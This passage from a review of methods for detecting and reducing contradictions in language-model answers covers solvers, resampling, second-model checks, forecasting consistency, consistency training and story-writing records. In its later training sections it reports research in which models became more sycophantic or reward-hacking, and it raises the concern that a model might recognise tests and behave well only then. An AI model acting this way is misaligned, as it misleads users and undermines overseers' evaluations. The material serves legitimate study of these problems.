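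Translations also leave out common knowledge. A person can see that "Flopsy is a rabbit" and "Flopsy is a turtle" conflict, but a solver treats them as compatible unless a premise states that no rabbit is a turtle. In another example, *Sequent-Prover* gives the answer "uncertain" because its premises do not state this. A language model could supply the missing facts, but any it got wrong would create new false conflicts.

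Rounded numbers can produce false contradictions. A market of $4.0 billion that grows 10% a year reaches $5.324 billion after three years. If a report rounds this to $5.3 billion and the translation treats every figure as exact, the solver will report a contradiction. The translation therefore needs a range for each number, but the text rarely gives one. "About $4 billion" could reasonably mean anything from $3.8 billion to $4.2 billion.

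Words such as "can", "probably" and "usually" are harder still. In Salla and colleagues' scheduling example, a model is asked whether Meeting A can overlap Meeting B. "Can overlap" means that the schedule permits an overlap, not that one occurs, and a simple true-or-false variable for "A overlaps B" can't represent that difference. Salla and colleagues leave logics for possibility and probability to future work. Ordinary prose is full of such words, along with vague ones like "significant" and "primary factor". A language model may check these better than a solver, despite its error rates, while a solver is better suited to figures, dates, schedules and explicit rules.

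## Does cross-checking make answers more accurate?

Cross-checking can make a set of answers much more consistent, but it usually adds only a few points of accuracy and sometimes none. Checkers find contradictions, although they miss many in long texts. There is strong evidence that checking removes contradictions in answers to logic questions. The claim that the final answers are more often true has the weakest support.

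### Consistent without being correct

Making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose a model answers yes to both a question and its negation, so exactly one answer is right. Flipping either answer removes the contradiction, but flipping the false answer makes both right, and flipping the true one makes both wrong. A program that chooses which answer to flip at random therefore raises consistency from 0% to 100% but leaves average accuracy at 50%.

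Suppose two answers contradict each other, one true and one false, and a program reverses one of them. If it picks the false answer with probability q, average accuracy on such pairs goes from 50% to q. A contradiction check therefore improves accuracy only if the program has information that helps it pick the false answer more than half the time.

Salla and colleagues measured both quantities for their solver-based repair. The table averages their results over five models.

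| Method | Per-question accuracy | Set-level consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Majority voting, 20 samples | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Majority voting, which never compares answers to different questions, improved accuracy slightly more than the repair did. But the repair raised consistency by 39 points, compared with 7 for majority voting.

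At least 9% of the repaired sets must have been consistent but still contained a wrong answer or an unnecessary "unknown". Of all the sets, 91% were consistent, but if 82% of answers were right and the sets were of equal size, at most 82% of sets could be entirely right. Reaching that maximum would require all the errors to fall in the other 18% of sets. If errors were independent, only about 38% of five-question sets would be entirely right, and more than half of all sets would be consistent but partly wrong.

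*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* provides the most direct evidence that checking improves accuracy. Its method, consistency-guided decoding, finds and repairs conflicts between answers using natural language inference, which classifies whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The method needs no extra training. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points on average. The largest gain in consistency was 19.7 points, for GPT-4o.

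These two averages may largely measure the same improvement. The benchmark probably counts a set as consistent only if every answer is right, and its sets average 3.9 questions. If errors were independent, a rise in accuracy from 83.0% to 85.8% would increase the share of fully correct sets by 6.7 points. For a model that starts at 70%, the same 2.8-point rise would add about 4 points. The gain in accuracy is therefore the more informative figure, equal to one extra right answer in about 36 questions.

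Some of that gain could come from giving the model another attempt. *When Corrective Hints Hurt* (2026) separates the two effects in a test of GPT-5.4 on 180 logic questions. The test used a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of definitions. The model's first answers matched the reasoner's on 43.9% of questions. A plain retry raised this to 81.7%, and a retry with the reasoner's verdict raised it to 97.8%. Adding a hint about how to correct the answer resulted in 67.2%, lower than the plain retry.

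Retrying alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the best improvement. The reasoner also supplied the answer key, so its verdict came close to giving the model the answer. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can use a reliable correction, which is easier than resolving a contradiction when nobody knows which side is right.

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tested two lighter remedies. One repeats each question and takes a majority vote. The other shows the model its earlier premises when asking about the conclusion. They cut GPT-4's failure rate from 18.7% to 9.1%. The second remedy means the model no longer answers each question in isolation, but that isolation is artificial in a product that can show a model its earlier answers.

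A lower failure rate here means fewer contradictions, but not necessarily fewer errors. If a model has accepted a false premise, a reminder may lead it to accept a false conclusion as well, making its answers more consistent but less accurate.

### Errors that repeat

The simplest form of cross-checking is to ask one model the same thing several times. In 2023 Niels Mündler and colleagues had a model write alternative versions of the sentences in a text, looked for contradictions between versions and removed the conflicting details. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced the same year, compares each sentence of an answer with several new answers to the same prompt and treats the sentence as suspect if the new answers don't support it.

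Semantic entropy, another method from 2023, sorts repeated answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, and ten that split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 1 bit. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Also in 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tried cross-examination, in which a second model asks the first one follow-up questions about a claim and looks for inconsistencies in the replies.

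All these methods depend on errors being unstable. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined stable errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models grow, resampling therefore misses a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

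Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models. The table gives the detectors' AUROC scores, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
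| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost automatically from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has close to zero entropy, so no correct answer can have much lower entropy. The drops for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't require a probe to fail on these errors.

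The last row is Tan and colleagues' own method, the cross-model probe. It gives the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and a trained classifier reads the verifier's internal activity. The final error score is

s = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

where s₁ comes from the probe on the original model, s₂ from the probe on the verifier, and λ sets the weight of each. The method runs the verifier once and needs no repeated answers. However, it requires labeled examples for training and access to the internals of both models, which users of most commercial models don't have.

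Much of the gain seems to come from using a stronger model. On science questions answered by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the original probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the score was 0.869 and the best λ was 1, which means the original model contributed nothing to the combined score. But a verifier can help without being stronger. A Llama verifier with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.845, even though its own probe did slightly worse than the original.

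Newer models also repeat their mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

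The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often, but its high-agreement answers were also wrong less often, 36% of the time on the same questions. In another part of the study, where it reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In Ding's smaller test of Claude models, the error rate for high-agreement answers was 36% for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6. An answer that reaches 80% agreement is therefore more likely to be correct from some models than from others.

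GPQA is deliberately difficult, and GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning first, so 48% is not a typical error rate. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports much lower rates of consistent but wrong answers for more recent models. Across ten ways of checking consistency, such as rewording the question or reordering its options, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3.5% to 9.7% for GPT-5.5.

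Checking for agreement can still save computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had settled, which took 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate of the majority answer.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistake. How much cross-checking helps depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly.

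| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 6% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | 90% | 40% |
| Error rate where the models agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, disagreement exposes nine in ten of the first model's mistakes, and the answers on which they agree are very reliable. If both are wrong on the same 6% of questions, disagreement exposes only four in ten of those mistakes, and 6.5% of the answers on which they agree are still wrong.

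Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with two formulas. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

b = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and the share of the more accurate model's errors that disagreement exposes is

C = 1 − b / min(p₁, p₂)

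In the example, b = 6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the formulas to pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They counted as errors only the false statements that a model accepted. When they used probes of the models' internal activity, disagreement exposed 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors on average, close to the figures in the second column of the example.

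Choosing models from different families made little difference. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, in the first formula, a lower correlation shrinks only the second term, and a less accurate partner increases the first term. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

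Adding a contradiction check catches some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, the check catches the shared error because the statements contradict each other. If both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check misses the error because each model is consistent and the two agree. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, depending on the dataset.

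Other studies also find that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

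Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters made the same error every time on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model with 14 billion made a self-consistent error. The two findings are compatible because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the larger Llama model may have correctly answered many of the questions that the Qwen model got wrong. Free-form questions also allow many different wrong answers, so two mistaken models are more likely to disagree.

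Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

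The nine judges chose between labels that included "contradiction". On the items that all nine got wrong, 51% of the confusions were reports of a contradiction where the answer key had none. A panel of checkers can therefore agree that there is a contradiction when there isn't one.

Recent frontier models also share failures. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions, apparently out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85, with 81 solved by both. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore solved only four of the nine questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, when it would have solved seven or eight if their errors were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, also solved four of the nine. The counts don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers to the other five. Where their answers differed, comparing them could still expose an error.

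### Which claim should go?

Finding a disagreement does not show which answer is right. In the second column of the example, the models disagree on 80 questions, and each is right on 40 of them. A program that always uses the first model's answer stays at 90% accuracy.

A third model could break the tie. If it were right on 90% of the disputed questions, accuracy would rise to 93.2%. But disputed questions are often harder than average, and if the third model were right on only 60% of them, accuracy would rise to 90.8%. Even with a perfect tie-breaker, accuracy could not exceed 94%, because the first two models agree on 60 wrong answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states that when a method selects one model's answer, accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In its data on 67 models, estimates based on the correlation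 between pairs of models underestimated β by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

For contradictions within one model's answers, He and colleagues keep the largest set of claims that don't contradict each other. This makes sense if false claims are rare and unrelated, but it can fail when several claims depend on one mistake. Suppose the market report uses a wrong 2024 value of $4.0 billion to calculate the sales of four suppliers, then gives the correct $6.0 billion in an appendix. The wrong value and the four figures based on it are consistent with each other, so the method keeps those five and deletes the correct value.

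Salla and colleagues prefer to keep earlier answers, which has a similar weakness. Still, telling a model which answers conflict seems to help a little. In their tests, average accuracy was 0.77 without a solver, 0.79 when the model retried a conflicting answer without further information, and 0.81 when it also saw the statements involved in the conflict.

When answers conflict, checking them against an outside source is a better guide than counting how often each one appears. For example, if a model gives two different revenue figures for a company, a person can find the correct one in the audited accounts but not by counting. Contradictions are useful here because a person or a search tool can use them to decide which claims to look up first.

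### Reconsidering without new information

Without outside evidence, a program can still ask the model to review its answer. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a)R − aH

where a is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model with 90% accuracy has nine right answers for every wrong one, so R must be more than nine times H for a review to help.

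Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points, because it started with far more right answers (89%) than wrong ones.

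The largest gains can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The model normally does far better on this test when it can write out its reasoning, so the first attempt probably didn't let it write out enough. A second attempt would then help even if the model hadn't recognized any mistake.

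The wording of the request also affects accuracy. In a test of five review instructions on 11 models, all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. Neutral wording lowered it the least, while stronger pressure to change the answer led models to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

Models are better at correcting their own answers when the answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but can be checked simply by substituting them into the formula. After the models reviewed their answers, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

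On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 1.3 percentage points. In another benchmark, tasks that were easier to verify tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.65. Stav and colleagues did not compare a review with other uses of the extra computation, such as majority voting.

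The same difference probably applies to contradictions. A model that derives x = 3 and then writes x = 5 can check both values in the equation, but a model that gives two birth years for an obscure painter has nothing comparable to test them against. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from errors that researchers insert into their mathematical reasoning, even within a single answer.

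### When nobody has the answer key

Consistency checks are most attractive where nobody can yet grade the answers. In the chess test described earlier, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proved that a superhuman engine had made errors, but they could not identify which of two inconsistent evaluations was wrong. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave incompatible probabilities for an event and its negation. Neither result shows whether a more consistent system is more accurate.

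Researchers can test whether cross-checking makes forecasts more accurate by waiting for the outcomes or by using questions whose answers became known after a model's training ended. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 from news articles. They generated related questions whose probabilities had to obey one of ten rules. For example, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

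They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For a question x and its negation, with forecasts p and q, the measure is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and give V ≈ 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is just as far from 100%, but give V ≈ 0.06. The second pair is worse because an event given a 1% chance should almost never happen, yet the 89% forecast implies that its chance is 11%.

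Paleka and colleagues compared these values with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The rule about A and B had the highest correlation on the website questions, 0.92. On the news questions its correlation was 0.71, while a similar rule for three events reached 0.75. The negation rule was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

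Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency predicted the scores somewhat better than general knowledge did. However, the comparison covered only a limited set of forecasters, all from 2024 or earlier.

Comparing forecasts from different models is a weaker check, because their errors tend to be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because even excellent forecasters who all give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount whether or not it happens. This less easily explains why the correlation is higher between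 models than between people.

Even if consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program asked for forecasts on related questions, then adjusted them to obey a rule. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

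If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, the nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 55%. Switching to them improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. This gain is tiny compared with the typical error of a forecast, and if the event does happen, the 45% forecast is worse than the original 50%.

A forecaster can also satisfy some of the rules without any knowledge of the subject. If it answers 50% to every question, it passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly, and its Brier score is always 0.25.

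## Can training or a running record of claims prevent contradictions?

Training and a running record of claims can both make contradictions rarer, but neither prevents them all. Training on groups of related answers has lowered contradiction rates in small models, mostly on the kinds of questions it covered. A running record helps most in very long stories, but a wrong entry can affect every later chapter.

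### Scoring related answers together

Pres and colleagues trace many inconsistencies to the way developers train models. In supervised training, a developer adjusts the model to maximize

Σ log p(y | x)

where x is an input, y is the desired answer and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. In both cases each answer gets its own score, so the objective cannot express a demand about how two answers relate.

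Suppose a model has no information about whether event A came before event B, and training gives one point per right answer. The model is asked "Did A come before B?" and "Did B come before A?" If it picks an order and answers both questions accordingly, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, for an average of one point. If it answers yes to both, it contradicts itself but always gets one point. The averages are the same, so this training does not favor consistent answers.

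Pres and colleagues propose adding a consistency function, φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ), that scores a whole group of questions and answers. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. A contradiction then lowers the score even if nobody knows which answer is wrong. With L for the ordinary objective and E[φ] for the average of φ over the model's answers, there are three ways to combine them:

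- A hard constraint allows only models that never break the rule: maximize L subject to E[φ] = 0.
- An added penalty makes contradictions costly: maximize L + λE[φ], where λ sets the cost.
- A projection finds the consistent probability distribution q that is closest to the model's own distribution p, and pulls the model toward it: maximize L − min KL(q‖p), where KL measures how far apart the two are. (The paper prints a plus sign here, but a distance has to be subtracted if the aim is to reduce it.)

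Hard constraints are difficult to impose through training, so developers usually enforce them when the model answers, by discarding outputs that violate them. Penalties suit reinforcement learning. The usual shortcut for projection is to run a single round of generating candidate answers, keeping those a checker finds consistent, and training the model on them.

L has to stay in the objective because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. A model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer when a question is reworded, so it would score perfectly on φ despite being useless.

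A consistency reward can also favor wrong answers if its weight, λ, is too large. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains models to make the same choice when the options appear in a different order. When there are two orders, each response scores +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong, plus λ if it agrees with the response to the other order or minus λ if it doesn't. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, a right answer that disagrees scores 1 − λ and a wrong answer that agrees scores λ − 1, so the wrong answer scores higher when λ is greater than 1.

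Ordinary training can also make answers consistent by making them more accurate. Pres and colleagues accept that this could happen with enough data, but argue that developers are running out of public text while the inconsistencies persist.

### What consistency training has achieved

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes an early method that tried to spread each fact a model learns to everything that follows from it. The paper calls a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible, and complete if it also gives high probability to whatever they imply. The method starts from seed documents, which can be trusted facts, new information from a user or the model's own text. The model then writes statements that each seed implies or contradicts. This can also spread a mistake. For example,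 from the false seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", the model derives that the UK is famous for country music.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow three rules when judging which of two items is better. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Its choice between A and B should stay the same when they swap places in the prompt. And if it picks A when asked which is better, it should pick B when asked which is worse.

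*Aligning with Logic* introduces REPAIR, a method that cleans up a set of pairwise comparisons and adds more. The paper compares three copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on deliberately corrupted comparisons, one on the repaired set, and one on the repaired set plus negated questions. Even the corrupted data made the model more consistent. The repaired data improved transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) and commutativity (the order in which two options appear doesn't change the choice). Only the copy trained on negated questions improved on negation, and it got slightly worse on the other two properties.

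Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalize the way instruction training did, so that a model trained on some rules also respects others. The negation result is evidence against this, as is Paleka and colleagues' finding that forecasts adjusted to obey some rules did not reliably obey others. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that, for models that judge whether a scenario complies with several rules, supervised training on consistent examples generalized poorly to new scenarios. The examples were also hard to collect because the models were so often inconsistent.

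The paper therefore uses reinforcement learning to reward the model when its verdict on the whole set of rules agrees with the verdicts on individual rules. Those individual verdicts come from the model as it was before this training, so the model may also learn to agree with its own mistakes.

Yadla reports one of the largest improvements in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*. The method rewrites logic problems using five rules that preserve their meaning, and penalizes the model if its internal activity differs between equivalent versions. It lowered the contradiction rates of Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples), while preserving accuracy.

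The unchanged accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds. For pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions, a contradiction means that exactly one answer is right, so

accuracy = share of pairs with both right + ½ × share of contradictory pairs

If contradictions fall by 20 percentage points and accuracy stays the same, the share of pairs with both answers right rises by 10 points, and so does the share with both wrong. Half of the removed contradictions have become consistent errors, which are harder to detect.

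A consistency reward also doesn't determine which side of a conflict should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their stated rules predict their behavior. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can remove the conflict by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule. Both outcomes score well, but a developer would usually care which one occurred.

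Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) apply the same kind of training to business advice in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They reward models for giving the same information when prompts are reworded, and separately for being helpful.

### When consistency training strengthens a fault

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open-weight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, then compared how common the fault was before and after consistency training. They tested seven methods, five of which train a model on its own selected, scored or revised answers. The other two train it to respond to a leading prompt as it would to a neutral one.

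The training examples meant to produce sycophancy were arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user proposed a wrong answer, for instance claiming that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. It reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples) in 72%, and reliance on misleading cues in half. The method that matches internal activity on leading and neutral prompts cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

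Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces stable habits and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A control experiment suggests that the selection step caused the rise in sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when models revised their answers before training on them, but fell by 0.7 points when they trained on one of their own answers per question with no scoring or revision.

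If one user proposes 8 and another proposes 6, a sycophantic model agrees with both and so contradicts itself. Training that makes a model more consistent on one kind of comparison can therefore make it less consistent on another.

The risk is probably smaller for ordinary chatbots. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani also point out that Irpan and colleagues (2025) used the two prompt-matching methods on normally trained models, whose answers to neutral prompts are usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers helps. Africa and Mani argue that their own models' neutral answers already contained the fault. Their published example doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its neutral prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with.

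They recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for safety again afterward. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it increased in 489 of 494 runs. Further fine-tuning of any kind might have caused some of this increase.

### Objections and replies

Pres and colleagues mention the sycophancy result but do not answer it directly. They do reply to several other objections.

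One objection is that φ only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to define which answers fit together. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do the judging. That is true of clear cases, but automatic judges still miss many contradictions, and a model trained against such a judge could learn to produce the contradictions that the judge misses.

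A model might also avoid contradictions by becoming vague or overcautious. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues propose combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behavior. Consistency might also make a model rigid where flexibility is useful. They call this an open question, and argue that in high-stakes work a predictable model could be worth some loss of accuracy.

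Another objection is that hand-designed structure in machine learning has often performed worse than larger general-purpose models. Pres and colleagues answer that φ constrains a model's behavior without changing its architecture, so developers can still scale the model up.

The most speculative concern is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognize when developers are testing it and behave well only during those tests. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately would be easier to oversee. They concede that consistent behavior doesn't guarantee honesty, and they don't argue for making models perfectly consistent.

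### Keeping a record while writing

A writing system can also try to prevent contradictions without changing the model. Wan and Chen built an agent, NSTAgent, that plans a story, fixes the outline and then writes one chapter at a time. The prompt for each chapter contains the outline and a structured record, but no earlier chapters. The agent can search or reread those if it chooses. The record has three parts:

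- Characters: where each one is, what they want, know and own, their relationships, and their physical and emotional condition.
- Past events: completed events that may matter later and are not already in the outline.
- Open promises: clues, questions and commitments that a later chapter has to resolve.

After each chapter, the agent replaces the entries for characters who have changed, adds new events and updates the promises:

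Fₜ = (Fₜ₋₁ ∪ new promises) \ fulfilled promises

where Fₜ is the list after chapter t. All other entries stay exactly as they were.

Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites after every chapter. Both systems used the same outlines. Exact facts in the summary can change with each rewrite. In one story, Dr. Vale gives her birth year as 1961 in an early chapter. A later summary has "approximately 1963", and near the end of the story her birth date is given as 6 February 1963.

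The table gives the number of contradictions the judge reported per 10,000 words.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a 10,000-word story in a single response, it produced 9.3 contradictions per 10,000 words. The summary barely reduced that rate, while the record cut it by 31%. Luna's rate was 8.0 when writing directly and 6.7 with the summary. The summary did slightly better than the record for Luna, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary.

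The record's advantage over the summary was largest at 100,000 words, where stories had 39% fewer contradictions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% fewer with Luna. The Luna result is less certain, because when Wan and Chen counted the kinds of error in each story instead of every contradiction, the record's advantage at that length was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The record is only part of the reason for the improvement. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 20,000-word stories, the full agent produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the record it produced 9.4, and without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting chapters it produced 9.8. Access to the original text seems to matter at least as much as the record. But Luna almost never searched earlier chapters and still did better with the record in longer stories.

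Keeping a running record of claims doesn't always reduce contradictions. DOME, which stores its record as a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), produced 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That was far more than writing directly produced, though Wan and Chen ran DOME on only 20 prompts.

Their record cost $1.32 per 100,000-word story to maintain, about the same as the summary ($1.39). It also grows, and by the end of one 110,700-word story it contained about 18,500 words, including 153 past events.

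Wan and Chen also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to write chapters and update the record. Its contradictions rose to 16.8 per 10,000 words during training before falling to 12.1, from 15.6 at the start. The result comes from a single training run and 20 prompts.

### Checking each scene first

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes one scene at a time and checks each scene before updating the record. It keeps fixed commitments, such as the rules of the fictional world, separate from facts that change, such as where a character is. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must make true and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against these conditions and rewrites the sentences that break them. If the scene still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system rejects it and leaves the record unchanged.

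Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter with three models on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench. On average, errors per 10,000 words fell from 0.41 to 0.06 in stories of at least 3,000 words, from 0.44 to 0.14 at 6,000 words, and from 0.36 to 0.17 at 12,000 words.

Some of these reductions rest on very few errors. With Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the reported reduction is 79%, but the published averages imply that direct writing and ConWriter each produced one error in 20 stories. ConWriter's error was in a story of about 14,000 words and direct writing's was in a story of about 3,000, so errors per word fell although the number of errors did not. The evidence is better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose errors fell from about ten to one at 3,000 words and from 16 to eight at 12,000.

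These rates cannot be compared with Wan and Chen's. Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing directly on the same benchmark, but Li, Yang and colleagues measured 0.66 errors per 10,000 words at the 12,000-word setting, while Wan and Chen measured 9.3 at the 10,000-word setting. The studies used different judges, which supports the earlier suspicion that the judge accounts for most such gaps.

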